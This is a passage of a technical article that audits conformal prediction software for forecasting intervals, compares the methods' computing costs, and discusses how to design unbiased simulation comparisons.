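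Manokhin has a stake in the result. The paper introduces Manokhin's own package, also called pyconformal, which competes with most of those in the audit, and presents it as more exact and much faster. But the scripts are public, and the most serious findings follow from arithmetic or published code. Manokhin also has friendly ties to one of the projects at fault. In its tutorial on conformal intervals, Nixtla, the company behind the statsforecast library, thanks Manokhin for advice.

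### Two past errors can't support a 90% interval

Nixtla's statsforecast and mlforecast packages hold back stretches of the series, called windows, and forecast each one from the data before it. Each window supplies one forecast error for each step of the horizon. Nixtla's *Conformal Prediction*, a reference page for mlforecast, lists a default of two windows, and statsforecast has the same default.

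If n past errors and one new error are exchangeable, the new one is the largest in size with probability 1/(n + 1). An interval that extends by the largest past error on each side of the forecast therefore covers the outcome with probability n/(n + 1). This is 67% with two past errors and 90% with nine. A user with four errors could still have a valid 80% interval.

Both libraries do slightly worse than 67%, because they take an ordinary 90% quantile and interpolate between neighbouring errors. In the sorted list of errors, this quantile sits at position 1 + 0.9(n − 1). For two errors of 30 and 78 units, the position is 1.9, and the half-width is 30 + 0.9 × 48 = 73.2. The error at rank k covers k/(n + 1) of outcomes on average, so the interpolated quantile covers about

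(1 + 0.9(n − 1)) / (n + 1)

The formula is exact if the absolute errors are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and close otherwise. With n errors, it puts coverage 0.8/(n + 1) below 90%, so it takes 79 errors to come within one percentage point. Manokhin checked the formula on 4,000 series of independent normal values. The measured range in the table covers the library's two options, which use signed or absolute errors. Results for mlforecast were within 0.3 points of these.

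| Past errors | Best possible with a finite interval | Formula for the interpolated quantile | Measured in statsforecast | Exact conformal rule, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (default) | 66.7% | 63.3% | 63.4–64.5% | No valid finite interval |
| 5 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 77.6–78.1% | No valid finite interval |
| 10 | 90.9% | 82.7% | 82.3–83.0% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 86.2% | 86.0–86.2% | 90.3% |

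The fault is easy to miss because Nixtla's advice is too optimistic. The statsforecast tutorial recommends at least two windows for reliable calibration and describes the coverage as theoretically guaranteed. A respondent in Nixtla's forum thread *Setting and tuning conformal_distribution* wrote that four or five windows are usually enough and that even two will do. By the formula, four windows give 74% coverage and five give 77%. The audit did not cover neuralforecast, Nixtla's library of neural forecasters, but that library's *Conformal Prediction* tutorial gives the same default of two.

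More windows would help, but short business series don't have enough data for them. According to the tutorial, the number of windows times the horizon must be less than the length of the series. Nine 12-month windows therefore take more than nine years of monthly data, whereas multi-step split conformal prediction needs 20 months of calibration data. A user with 20 windows can correct the quantile by requesting a higher level. With absolute errors, requesting 94.7% puts the quantile at position 19, the correct conformal rank for a 90% interval.

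Darts, another Python forecasting library, has a milder version of the problem. When it has too few errors, it uses the largest one without a warning. In the audit, its 90% intervals covered 75% of outcomes with three past errors. By default it uses all available errors, which avoids the problem on long series. Its source code rounds the position of the ordinary quantile up to a whole number, which often but not always gives the right rank. With 11 errors, the position is exactly 10, so Darts takes the tenth smallest error, which covers 10/12 or 83% of outcomes. The conformal rule would take the eleventh.

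The shortfall almost disappears in large samples. With 672 errors, the code's choice gives 89.9% coverage on exchangeable data. In Darts' user guide *Conformal Prediction Models*, 672 hourly errors gave 90.2% coverage over a year of household electricity use in Zurich.

### Births, a river and electricity demand

Manokhin tested whether the faults matter on real data, using three public series: daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River, and hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. At each of 1,500 successive dates, statsforecast predicted the next 7 days or 24 hours. Its forecast was the last value for the river and the value from one season earlier for the other two. All the intervals in the table surround these same forecasts, so the differences come entirely from the interval step. The target coverage was 90%, and each width is a median,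 in the units of the series.

| Interval | Births: coverage | Births: width | River: coverage | River: width | Electricity: coverage | Electricity: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| statsforecast, 2 windows | 61.1% | 518 | 66.0% | 10.7 | 64.7% | 1,015 |
| statsforecast, 10 windows | 80.8% | 890 | 79.2% | 29.0 | 82.4% | 1,839 |
| Multi-step split | 91.0% | 1,234 | 91.3% | 74.8 | 90.8% | 2,393 |
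| AcMCP without its error forecast | 89.9% | 2,025 | 89.7% | 233 | 89.3% | 5,941 |

The statsforecast intervals had coverage close to the 63% and 83% that the formula predicts for independent errors, although real forecast errors aren't independent. Their median width makes them look better than they are, because an interval based on two errors is usually narrow but occasionally very wide. AcMCP, which adjusts its half-width after every outcome, also reached the target, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3 times as wide as those of multi-step split conformal prediction.

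Multi-step split had much more data in this comparison. It used every error known at the time of the forecast, well over a thousand for each horizon by the end, while statsforecast had two or ten. When Manokhin limited multi-step split to the latest 200 errors, its coverage was still between 88.4% and 89.6%. Statsforecast also had low coverage on the river series when automatic exponential smoothing replaced the simple forecasts. Its default covered 63.4% and ten windows covered 79.5%, compared with 90.0% for multi-step split.

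Ten errors would have been enough for a valid 90% interval if the errors were exchangeable, because an interval based on the largest of ten covers 10/11, or about 91%, of outcomes. The software instead uses a value just above the second largest. The correct interval would have been wider, and its width would have depended only on the largest error.

### Why the adaptive level must be free to go below zero

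At a 90% target, adaptive conformal inference lowers its working level nine times as far after a miss as it raises it after a hit. Once the level is below zero, the interval is infinite and the next outcome is certain to be a hit. As Gibbs and Candès (2021) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the level therefore never falls below zero by more than the step size γ, and over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

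(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting level. With γ = 0.05, a starting level of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, the share of misses can't exceed 10.6%, whatever the data do.

The proof adds up all the changes in level, so every miss must lower the level by the full amount. Suppose γ is 0.05 and a series drifts so fast that every finite interval misses. A miss at a level of 0.005 lowers the level to −0.040. The method then issues nine infinite intervals, which bring the level back to 0.005, and the next interval misses. Exactly one outcome in ten falls outside its interval, which meets the guarantee, but the infinite intervals have no practical use.

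If the software stops the level from going below zero (clipping), the same miss lowers it only from 0.005 to 0, and a single infinite interval brings it back. The next interval misses again, so half of all outcomes fall outside their intervals, and the method never corrects this.

The source code of MAPIE, which Manokhin describes as the most widely used Python package for conformal prediction, clips the level to between 0 and 1 after every update. On three drifting series, MAPIE's miss rates at a 10% target were 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4%, while the theorem's upper limit is 10.6%. The same algorithm without clipping had a miss rate of 10.1%. TorchCP, a library for neural networks, keeps the level at 1/(n + 1) or higher, so its widest interval uses the largest past error and is never infinite. Its miss rate was 14.0% when the errors followed a random walk.

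On independent data, MAPIE's version missed 10.1% of outcomes and the unclipped version 10.0%. The level rarely gets near zero on such data, so MAPIE's version passes a routine coverage test. Clipping also matters more when the step size γ is larger. From a starting level of 0.1, the level falls below zero after 23 misses in a row with γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, but after only three with γ = 0.05.

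The reason to use adaptive conformal intervals is their coverage in bad periods. Gibbs and Candès applied them to the daily volatility of 12 shares and measured coverage over two-year periods. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, ordinary conformal intervals failed to maintain coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive intervals kept it near 90%.

Clipping also makes the intervals look narrower. After three straight misses with γ = 0.05, the original method issues eight infinite intervals and the clipped version issues one. Zaffran and colleagues studied this step size in 2022. An example in MAPIE's documentation, *Adaptive conformal predictions for time series, Zaffran et al. (2022)*, reproduces part of their work with MAPIE's own code. On drifting data, that code would produce fewer infinite intervals and more misses than the published algorithm.

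TorchCP's version of AgACI, the method that combines many step sizes, has a more serious fault. It carries no information from one step to the next and gives every step size the same weight throughout. It missed 44.5%, 38.2% and 27.5% of outcomes on three drifting series, but 10.0% on independent data. AgACI was the best method in the simulation by Zaffran and colleagues.

### Faults that make intervals narrower

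Several other faults produce intervals that are too short, which makes a method look better when average widths are compared. One affects methods that divide each past error by an estimate of how hard the case was, often based on the errors of the most similar cases, its nearest neighbours. In crepes, each calibration case counts as its own neighbour if the user follows one of the package's example notebooks. If the estimate is the average error of five neighbours, a calibration case's error can then never be more than five times its estimate. A new case has no such limit because its error isn't known yet and can't be included in the estimate. Coverage at a 90% target was 83.6% with five neighbours and 88.1% with the default of 25. TorchCP has the same fault.

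The package conformal-tights computes two intervals for each case and returns the narrower one. With 5,000 rows, the two covered 90.6% and 91.3% of outcomes when used alone, but the narrower of them covered only 87.2%. With fewer than 1,414 training rows, the package skips the conformal correction, and at 300 rows its intervals covered 80.6% of outcomes on average over eight public datasets. Yet with 5,000 rows, its intervals had a better interval score than those from split conformal prediction and conformalized quantile regression (CQR) on four of five datasets. A user who cares more about the score than about exact coverage might reasonably prefer the package if the trade-off were disclosed.

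TorchCP also includes a variant of CQR whose correction is nearly zero. The variant covered 57.6% of outcomes, the same as the uncorrected limits, while the library's ordinary CQR covered 90.1% on the same data.

Code that researchers release with their papers can have similar faults. Conformal interquantile regression (CIR) predicts a grid of quantiles and starts from the shortest interval between two neighbouring quantiles. It repeatedly adds the shorter adjacent interval until the window reaches a calibrated size. The released code calibrates with this growing window but predicts with the shortest window made of the same number of intervals, which may lie somewhere else. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, because calibration and prediction use different rules.

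The effect is clearest in Manokhin's test on outcomes with two peaks, at an 80% target:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| CQR | 80.1% | 6.29 |
| CIR, authors' rule | 76.9% | 6.16 |
| CIR, corrected | 80.6% | 7.10 |

The faulty version's intervals are 2% narrower than CQR's, while the corrected version's are 13% wider. On skewed outcomes, the correction hardly changes the width of CIR's intervals, which are about 10% narrower than CQR's with or without it.

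The crepes package computes correct intervals but has an error in its scoring function. When forecast distributions are scaled by difficulty, the function multiplies part of the continuous ranked probability score by the difficulty estimate twice. With a difficulty estimate of 5, it returned 7.19 when the correct score was 2.19. A study that used this function to rank methods would place crepes far too low.

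### What the audit found to be correct

The basic split conformal routines of the four main libraries (MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP) met their target in every coverage test. MAPIE's regression methods met theirs in 78 of 84 configurations and did not run in the other six because there were too few calibration errors. All 114 crepes settings were correct.

Manokhin also compared the calibrated half-width with the exact rank in 1,240 combinations of sample size and nominal level. In 184 combinations, no finite interval is valid. These four libraries and conformalforecast, another Nixtla package, never returned an interval that was too narrow. MAPIE and TorchCP had no errors.

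In 40 cases, crepes used an error one rank too high, because a computer stores 0.9 only approximately. For a 90% interval from 19 errors, the code computes 20 × (1 − 0.9), gets a number just below 2 and rounds it down to 1, so it takes the largest error instead of the second largest. For the shop with 19 past errors, crepes would give an interval of 500 ± 131 instead of 500 ± 78. This makes the interval wider than necessary but does not reduce coverage.

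Correct code doesn't guarantee coverage on dependent data. In Manokhin's package, SPCI covered 85% and EnbPI 89% at a 90% target when the errors were strongly autocorrelated. These shortfalls come from the methods themselves. Manokhin also wrote the 365 tests, so the package has not had the outside scrutiny that the other packages received here.

### Published results that may depend on the code

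Sabashvili's benchmark on monthly sales is the clearest case. Multi-step split conformal prediction ranked first, while the conformal option in statsforecast missed its 90% target. Manokhin points out that both use the same idea but differ in how many errors they use and which quantile of those errors they take. The benchmark used default settings, so the statsforecast intervals probably came from two errors per horizon, too few to reach 90% coverage even on ideal data. The result is therefore not evidence against conformal prediction itself.

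Sabashvili's AcMCP result may also depend on a software default. By default, the R package conformalForecast sets one of AcMCP's scales to the largest error in the whole history, including errors from after the forecast was made. If the benchmark used that default, some of the AcMCP widths relied on future information.

A clipped level might also explain why adaptive conformal inference covered only 90% at a 95% target in Manokhin's earlier one-step comparison, even though its update rule should have prevented that shortfall. Manokhin doesn't identify which published studies used faulty versions, so these links are conjecture until someone reruns the comparisons.

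Some of the faults were public before the audit. A user had reported the statsforecast behaviour as issue 1349 on the project's tracker, but Nixtla had not changed the default. An outside contributor had offered MAPIE a fix for a faulty risk bound, but the project closed it without adopting it. Manokhin found no existing report of MAPIE's clipping, but searched only issue titles. The findings apply to the latest releases of November 20 to 25, 2026, and no maintainer appears to have replied publicly in the days since the paper came out.

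## What the methods cost to run

Two correct programs can produce identical intervals and differ in speed by a factor of several thousand. But each method also requires some computation that better programming can't remove. That amount depends on how many models the method has to fit and how much work it repeats for every new forecast.

### Counting fits

The table gives these counts for one series and one horizon, where n is the number of calibration errors.

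| Method | Fits of the forecaster | Work for each new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric formula | 1 | A few arithmetic operations |
| Bootstrap | 1 | Often 1,000 or more simulated futures |
| Split conformal, one fit | 1 | Two additions, after n forecasts and a sort |
| Split conformal, refitting at each past date | n + 1 | Two additions, after a sort |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1 | A new quantile |
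| CV+ | 10 | 10 forecasts and a search through past errors |
| EnbPI | 25 | 25 forecasts and a quantile |
| SPCI | 1 | A fit of the error model |
| Full conformal | None in advance | One fit for every trial value |

CV+ takes more computing than split conformal prediction but less than full conformal prediction. It typically divides the past data into ten parts and fits ten models, each without one of the parts. The error for each observation then comes from a model that was not fitted to it.

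The number of fits matters most when each fit is slow. In tests by Ebrahim and colleagues, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds on a seasonal series of 96 observations. At that speed, a parametric interval takes 2.4 seconds, an ensemble of 25 models takes a minute, and refitting at 40 past dates takes about a minute and a half. Full conformal prediction with 100 trial values takes four minutes for a single forecast. Calibrating a pretrained forecaster on 40 dates requires only 40 forecasts, which take a second or two.

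The original block conformal method can take far more computing time. According to Stocker and colleagues, it re-estimates the model for every trial value and every rearrangement of the blocks. With 100 trial values and 150 rearrangements, one forecast requires 15,000 fits, which would take ten hours at ARIMA's speed. If the fitting procedure ignores the order of the observations, one fit per trial value is enough.

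A bootstrap interval based on 1,000 simulated futures of 12 months takes 12,000 steps of the model for each series. In exponential smoothing, a step is a few additions and multiplications, so compiled code could simulate 10,000 series in seconds. With a neural network, each step is a complete forecast, and the simulation can become the slowest part of the work.

SPCI and AcMCP fit a second model to the forecast errors. At every step, SPCI as published fits a random forest, and AcMCP fits a moving-average model for each horizon beyond the first. This work is the same whether the forecaster is a large network or simply repeats the last value, so it accounts for most of the computing time when the forecaster runs quickly.

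AcMCP's running time also grows faster than the number of intervals it produces. In *pyconformal*, 1,000 steps with 6 horizons took 2.5 seconds, and 3,000 steps with 12 horizons took 127 seconds, about 50 times as long for six times as many intervals. Each fit uses the whole history up to that point, and the model for horizon h estimates h − 1 coefficients.

### Seven methods on the same forecasts

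For each dataset, Jin and colleagues trained one forecaster, stored its forecasts, and then timed seven conformal methods on them. The times cover calibration and the construction of all the test intervals, but not training or running the forecaster.

NexCP is weighted conformal prediction with exponential weights. ResCP feeds recent errors into a neural network with fixed random weights and gives more influence to past errors that left the network in a similar state. RCCP, Jin and colleagues' method, finds the most similar past situations, sets the interval's limits from the errors in them, and then scales the interval by one calibrated factor.

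The table shows their results for hourly air pollution at 12 sites in Beijing, with a recurrent neural network as the forecaster and a 95% coverage target. The test period includes about 84,000 forecasts.

| Method | Time | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NexCP | 35 | 93.9% | 87.8 | 134.6 |
| Split conformal | 36 | 95.1% | 90.0 | 152.0 |
| RCCP | 71 | 95.2% | 80.6 | 117.4 |
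| ResCP | 101 | 94.7% | 84.2 | 134.3 |
| EnbPI | 145 | 89.6% | 70.6 | 149.8 |
| HopCPT | 265 | 94.8% | 89.2 | 149.6 |
| SPCI | 664 | 94.1% | 86.7 | 145.8 |

Jin and colleagues don't state the unit for their times or the hardware they used. The unit is almost certainly seconds, since *ResCP* (2025) reports times of similar size in seconds for the same kind of air data.

Spending more time did not reliably improve the intervals. SPCI took 18 times as long as split conformal prediction and improved the interval score by 4%. NexCP took no longer than split conformal and improved the score by 11%, although its coverage was one percentage point below the target. EnbPI took four times as long and missed the coverage target by more than 5 percentage points. RCCP had the best score and took twice as long as split conformal, but its inventors had an interest in showing that it worked well.

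Some of these times leave out much of the computation a method needs. Because every method used the same stored forecasts, the 145 seconds for EnbPI can't include training its 25 forecasters. SPCI ran in a lighter implementation because fitting a random forest at every step was too slow for datasets of this size. The times also appear to exclude the search for good settings. Split conformal has nothing to tune, but the grid for ResCP has 10,584 combinations, and trying them all would probably take hours even on the small wind dataset.

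The 36 seconds for split conformal, by contrast, is much more than the method needs. In *pyconformal*, four packages each took less than 10 milliseconds to compute a million split conformal intervals from 200,000 calibration errors. Jin and colleagues' times for split conformal are 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds per forecast on all four datasets, which suggests that their code repeats a calculation for each forecast in a loop. EnbPI takes about 1.7 milliseconds per forecast on every dataset, and SPCI takes between 6 and 8. The table's times for the fastest methods are therefore probably due more to the loop than to the methods themselves.

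The 2025 study timed five of the same methods on the air data and on solar records from 50 sites. Both sets of times below are presumably in seconds and are for 90% intervals around a recurrent neural network's forecasts.

| Method | Air, 2026 study | Air, 2025 study | Solar, 2026 study | Solar, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 35 | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| NexCP | 36 | 29 | 96 | 66 |
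| ResCP | 103 | 35 | 323 | 53 |
| SPCI | 665 | 351 | 1,964 | 1,040 |
| HopCPT | 263 | 1,839 | 862 | 4,575 |

The timings conflict most clearly for HopCPT, which took less than half as long as SPCI in the 2026 study and more than four times as long in the 2025 one. HopCPT has to train a network, so its time depends on when training stops, and Jin and colleagues stopped early to limit the running time. In the 2025 study, its time on the solar data varied by about 30% between runs.

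In *ResCP*, HopCPT took about 200 times as long as split conformal on the air data and got a worse interval score, 140.5 against 126.4. On the solar data, its score was 34% better than split conformal's.

Times within a single paper can also measure different things. *State-Matched Sequence Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that its times are not a controlled comparison. Its HopCPT times cover one training run of the network, while those for its proposed method cover the full procedure on one dataset.

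None of these timing studies includes a parametric interval, whose calibration time would be close to zero.

### Replaying a history and forecasting live

Once past forecasts are stored, multi-step split conformal prediction needs little more than a ranking of errors for each horizon. For a history of 3,000 points and 12 horizons, the R package conformalForecast took 42 seconds and Manokhin's package took 0.01 seconds to produce identical intervals. Most R code runs line by line through an interpreter, whereas Manokhin's package compiles its main loops to machine code. It also updates a sorted record of past errors instead of sorting them again at each date.

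Speed comparisons for adaptive conformal inference depend heavily on whether the method is tested on old data or used live. In a test on old data, all the outcomes are known at the start, so software can request every forecast in one call and rank all the errors once. In live use, outcomes arrive one at a time, and the software has to update the interval and call the forecaster again before the next one.

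MAPIE calls the forecaster at every step, even during a replay. Manokhin's package calls it once, which accounts for much of its speed advantage. The table gives the time per step in microseconds.

| Task | MAPIE | Manokhin's package | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a history | 410 | 0.2 | About 2,000 |
| One row at a time, linear forecaster | 570 | 90 | 6 to 8 |
| One row at a time, forecaster that takes no time | 620 | 9.3 | 67 |
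| One row at a time, forecaster that takes 100 microseconds | 695 | 111 | 6 |

The last two rows use a dummy forecaster to isolate the conformal step. The interval software matters less as the forecaster gets slower. If one forecast takes a second, MAPIE adds 0.06% to that time, and no user would notice the difference between the packages. EnbPI follows the same pattern, with a factor of at least 400 in replay and 2.5 in live use.

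Memory can also become a limit before running time does. For CV+ with 5,000 training rows and 20,000 forecasts, MAPIE needed 3.1 gigabytes and Manokhin's package needed 3 megabytes. MAPIE builds a table with a cell for every pair of training row and forecast, here 100 million cells. With 20,000 training rows, it failed on a machine with 7 gigabytes of memory.

Manokhin's times exclude compilation, which translates a function into machine code the first time a user runs it. Compilation takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per function, and the result stays on disk for later runs. If compilation took three seconds, the first run of the multi-step test would be about 14 times faster than R rather than 4,000 times faster.

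Almost all the measurements come from one rented machine with two processor cores, and each is a single run or the best of three. One competing package took between 61.5 and 75 seconds on the same task in different runs. Differences of 20% could therefore be noise, though variation of that size can't explain a factor of 1,000. Manokhin also has an interest in the results, because one of the packages he timed is his own.

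### Extending a calibration instead of rebuilding it

When a new outcome arrives, the simplest program adds it to the series and recalculates everything, including intervals for past dates. A program can instead store the past errors and each method's current state, and process only the new outcome. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, measured how much time this saves.

Wang and Girolimetto used electricity prices for New South Wales in 15-minute steps and the Australian market operator's published forecasts for up to an hour ahead. The initial calibration covered 2,784 prices from April 1 to 29, 2026. The 96 prices of April 30 then arrived in 24 hourly batches of four. After each batch, they updated four methods in both ways on a laptop with a 14-core processor.

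Rebuilding took about 39 seconds per batch and extending took 0.11 seconds, roughly 350 times less. Over the day, rebuilding took 943 seconds in total and extending took 2.7 seconds. Both gave the same intervals as long as the forecasting function and the settings stayed the same. A user who changes a setting, such as the length of the calibration window, has to rebuild.

The table shows the time per batch and the quality of the 90% intervals over the main test period. One of the four methods, conformal PID control, adjusts the half-width as AcMCP does but uses a simpler forecast of the next error.

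| Method | Seconds to rebuild | Seconds to extend | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.0 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.9 | 0.01 | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 |
| PID control | 5 to 7 | 0.01 | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| AcMCP | 28 to 29 | 0.05 | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 |

Compared with split conformal, AcMCP takes 14 times as long to rebuild, and its interval score is 1% worse in New South Wales and between 0.3% and 5% better in the other four regions. In live use, extending either method takes 0.05 seconds, so the extra time mainly affects people who test AcMCP on long histories.

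Extending rather than rebuilding would probably save a typical forecaster more time than it did in the experiment. The point forecasts in the experiment were ready-made, so repeating them for all 2,593 past dates took only about 0.7 seconds. Zaborowski and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds to fit automatic ARIMA on long monthly series. With a model that takes that long, a rebuild would add 48 minutes of fitting, while extending would add four fits.

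Running times measured on one machine are also a poor guide to those on another. The R package's split conformal function took about 1.2 milliseconds per interval in Manokhin's test and 0.2 milliseconds in this one. The two tests used different processors, calibration history lengths and package versions.

### When an extra second matters

Computing time usually grows in proportion to the number of series. The exception is fitting one forecaster to many series, as Jin and colleagues did with a single network for all 12 air-quality sites. For a retailer with 3,000 products, an extra second per series adds 50 minutes, which hardly matters for a monthly forecast that runs overnight. With 100,000 series, the same second adds about 28 hours on one thread. Separate series can run in parallel, so 32 threads would cut this to under an hour.

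Adding horizons takes almost no extra computation for parametric intervals, because the formula gives the intervals for all 12 months from one fit. In multi-step split conformal prediction, one refit at each past date supplies the errors for all the horizons. AcMCP is the most likely to need more computation as horizons are added, because its error models grow with the horizon.

A slow program causes the most delay when updates are frequent. If a user rebuilds after every batch, each rebuild takes longer than the last, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. For the New South Wales prices, a year of hourly rebuilds would take about 29 days of computing, assuming that the time per rebuild grows in proportion to the length of the history. Extending instead of rebuilding would take 16 minutes.

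A deadline can limit how many series a method can handle. If new prices arrive every 15 minutes and rebuilding AcMCP and its forecasts takes 29 seconds, one laptop running the rebuilds in sequence could keep up with 31 price series. By extending them instead of rebuilding, it could keep up with thousands.

Replay speed matters in simulation studies because they run each method over many replications. A study with four processes, 1,000 replications of each and 300 test points per replication has 1.2 million steps per method. At the speeds reported in *pyconformal*, adaptive conformal inference would take about 8 minutes in MAPIE and a quarter of a second in Manokhin's package. SPCI would take nearly 10 hours with a loop like the one in its original paper, at 29 milliseconds per step, and a little over an hour in Manokhin's version. A researcher with the slower code may run only 50 replications,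 which makes the Monte Carlo error more than four times as large.

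## How to design a fair comparison

The studies described so far contradict each other about some methods. SPCI, which predicts the next error from recent ones, beat the last-value baseline on more series than any other method did when Manokhin forecast 2,217 series one step ahead. It had the lowest coverage of any method when Sabashvili forecast sales up to 12 months ahead. EnbPI, which averages many copies of a forecaster, covered about 90% of outcomes on all four processes that Stocker and colleagues simulated, but it missed the 90% target in Sabashvili's benchmark.

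### Why the results conflict

The table sets out the choices behind these results, along with those of the 2022 simulation by Zaffran and colleagues.

| | Four simulated processes (2025) | Simulated dependent errors (2022) | 2,217 public series | Monthly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 12 |
| Base forecaster | Autoregression | Random forest | Ridge regression on recent values | Automatic ARIMA |
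| Past data | 300 points for fitting, 300 errors | 200 points | 800 points | Not stated |
| Nominal level | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| SPCI | Not tested | Not tested | 89% coverage, beat the baseline most often | Lowest coverage |
| EnbPI | About 90% coverage | Too low under strong dependence | At most 91% coverage | Below 90% |

The two results for SPCI are less contradictory than they look, because its coverage fell short of the target in both studies. Sabashvili scored only the methods that met the coverage target, while Manokhin scored them all. Sabashvili's rule would have excluded every method in Manokhin's one-step test, because even the baseline, which had the best coverage, reached only 91% at a nominal 95%.

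The rest of this explanation is inferred, because no study has varied these choices one at a time. The forecast horizon probably matters most. For one-step forecasts, SPCI can use the error that has just occurred, but for 12-month forecasts, the latest known error comes from a forecast made a year earlier and shares no shocks with the error SPCI has to predict.

How much SPCI can gain depends on the base forecaster. If the forecaster's errors follow a first-order autoregression with correlation r between neighbouring errors, predicting them multiplies the interval's width by √(1 − r²). This makes the interval 13% narrower for r = 0.5 and 2% narrower for r = 0.2. ARIMA is designed to leave no correlation in its one-step errors, whereas a ridge regression fitted to recent values may leave some.

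The amount of past data also affects coverage, and monthly sales series are usually short. If a method takes the 5% and 95% points of past errors by ordinary interpolation, the interval between them covers 89.8% of outcomes on average with 800 independent errors, but only 85.6% with 40. SPCI also searches for the shortest interval, which lowers coverage further when there are few past errors.

The nominal level is unlikely to explain why SPCI's results differ between the two tests. A 95% interval requires more extreme quantiles of the error distribution than a 90% interval, and these are harder to estimate, which should have hurt SPCI more in Manokhin's test than in Sabashvili's.

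For EnbPI, the main difference is probably where the past errors come from. In the standard method, the model copies that supply the error at a past point were not trained on that point but were trained on its neighbours. If the noise drifts slowly, these copies have partly learned its level, so the recorded errors are smaller than errors on future data. Stocker and colleagues avoided this by taking the starting errors from data that no copy was trained on, and their autoregression left almost independent errors anyway.

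Software may also have affected the results. EnbPI fits copies of the forecasting model to randomly drawn past points. That works for a regression on recent values, but ARIMA needs the months in order. Sabashvili points to the public code for EnbPI and SPCI but doesn't explain how that code worked with ARIMA.

### A framework for simulation studies

A simulation can separate these causes, because the researcher controls the process and can change one choice at a time. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, divide the planning of such a study into five parts, known by the acronym ADEMP:

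- **Aims.** The researcher decides what to find out. Showing that a method can work calls for different data than finding out where it breaks.
- **Data-generating mechanisms.** These are the random processes that produce the data, including the sample sizes and every factor that varies.
- **Estimands.** An estimand is the true quantity that the methods try to estimate. Interval forecasts target a future value instead, so the quantity of interest is the probability that an interval contains that value.
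- **Methods.** The list should include every serious contender, with exact settings and software versions.
- **Performance measures.** For intervals, these are coverage, width, the interval score and computing time, each with its Monte Carlo error.

Morris and colleagues recommend varying the factors in all combinations where possible, since they may interact. For example, heavy tails might do little harm with 300 past errors but a lot with 30. A study that changed one factor at a time from a single starting point would miss this interaction.

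In a review of 100 articles from the 2015 volume of a medical statistics journal, each containing a simulation, 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo error. Only four of the 87 that gave a single number of replications justified it. Coverage was a common measure, but only 11 of the 80 articles that could have reported the length of confidence intervals did so.

Among the studies discussed here, Ebrahim and colleagues' comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical methods is the clearest example of this framework in forecasting.

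### How comparisons become biased

A well-organised study can still favour one method. The statistician Bradley Efron once wrote that "it is very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison", because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less work into the older method. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) quote this remark in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* and trace the problem to incentives, since the people who invent a method usually also devise the data that test it and need their method to outperform the others.

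Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how little manipulation this takes. They made up a regression method that they expected to be no better than the elastic net, a standard regression that shrinks its coefficients. A simulation planned in advance confirmed that the two performed almost identically. They then made the new method look superior in three steps:

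1. They changed the simulated data, adding a nonlinear effect and making most predictors irrelevant.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison.
3. They reported only the settings with few cases per predictor, where the new method did best.

Researchers can plausibly excuse each step, for example by citing a journal's length limit. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot detect these steps.

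An analyst can change how methods rank without altering any data. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a published benchmark of 13 methods for predicting cancer survival. They combined nine selections of the datasets, two performance measures, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of averaging, which gave 288 rankings. Eight methods came first at least once, and another four came second at least once. Ten came last or tied for last at least once. The choice of datasets and the performance measure changed the rankings most.

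A new method can do worse outside its inventors' own study even if they reported their results honestly. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method on the study design used by the inventors of the other method in its pair. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers, mainly because the data were different. The researchers suggest that differences in expertise and field of application may also have contributed. Similarly, Manokhin's own method, CSP, did worse than the last-value baseline on most series one step ahead, but much better over the longer horizons that Manokhin designed it for.

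According to *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), a review of articles in seven computational science journals found that papers proposing a new method very often named it the winner and never judged it negatively.

Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, argue for studies with no new method to promote. They set three conditions: the comparison itself is the main purpose, the researchers are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and measures rationally. They also warn that even honest researchers tend to accept poor results caused by a programming error in a rival method, but would keep looking for the error in their own. The comparisons by Sabashvili, by Stocker and colleagues and by Ebrahim and colleagues meet the first condition. Because Sabashvili used default settings, software faults may still have been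 mistaken for properties of the methods.

Researchers can also have different people make the data and write the code for the methods. Thiébaut, Perperouglou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, which compares methods that correct for inaccurate measurements. One team simulated five datasets, and three other teams wrote their code without knowing the true curves behind the data. The first team then ran the finished code on 150 new datasets, and then on ten replications of each.

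A comparison may not stay fully blinded. After the true curves became known, some group members worried that one of the curve-fitting techniques had been a poor choice, and the group added another without blinding. It disclosed the change, so readers can treat the results from the added technique with more caution.

### What every method should receive

A comparison of interval methods should use the same stored point forecasts for every method. Otherwise a better interval score may come from a better forecast rather than a better interval method, as may have happened in Sabashvili's benchmark. Every method should run on the same simulated series and receive each outcome at the same time. If one method updates after every outcome and another keeps a fixed width, the comparison measures the value of new information as well as the quality of the methods.

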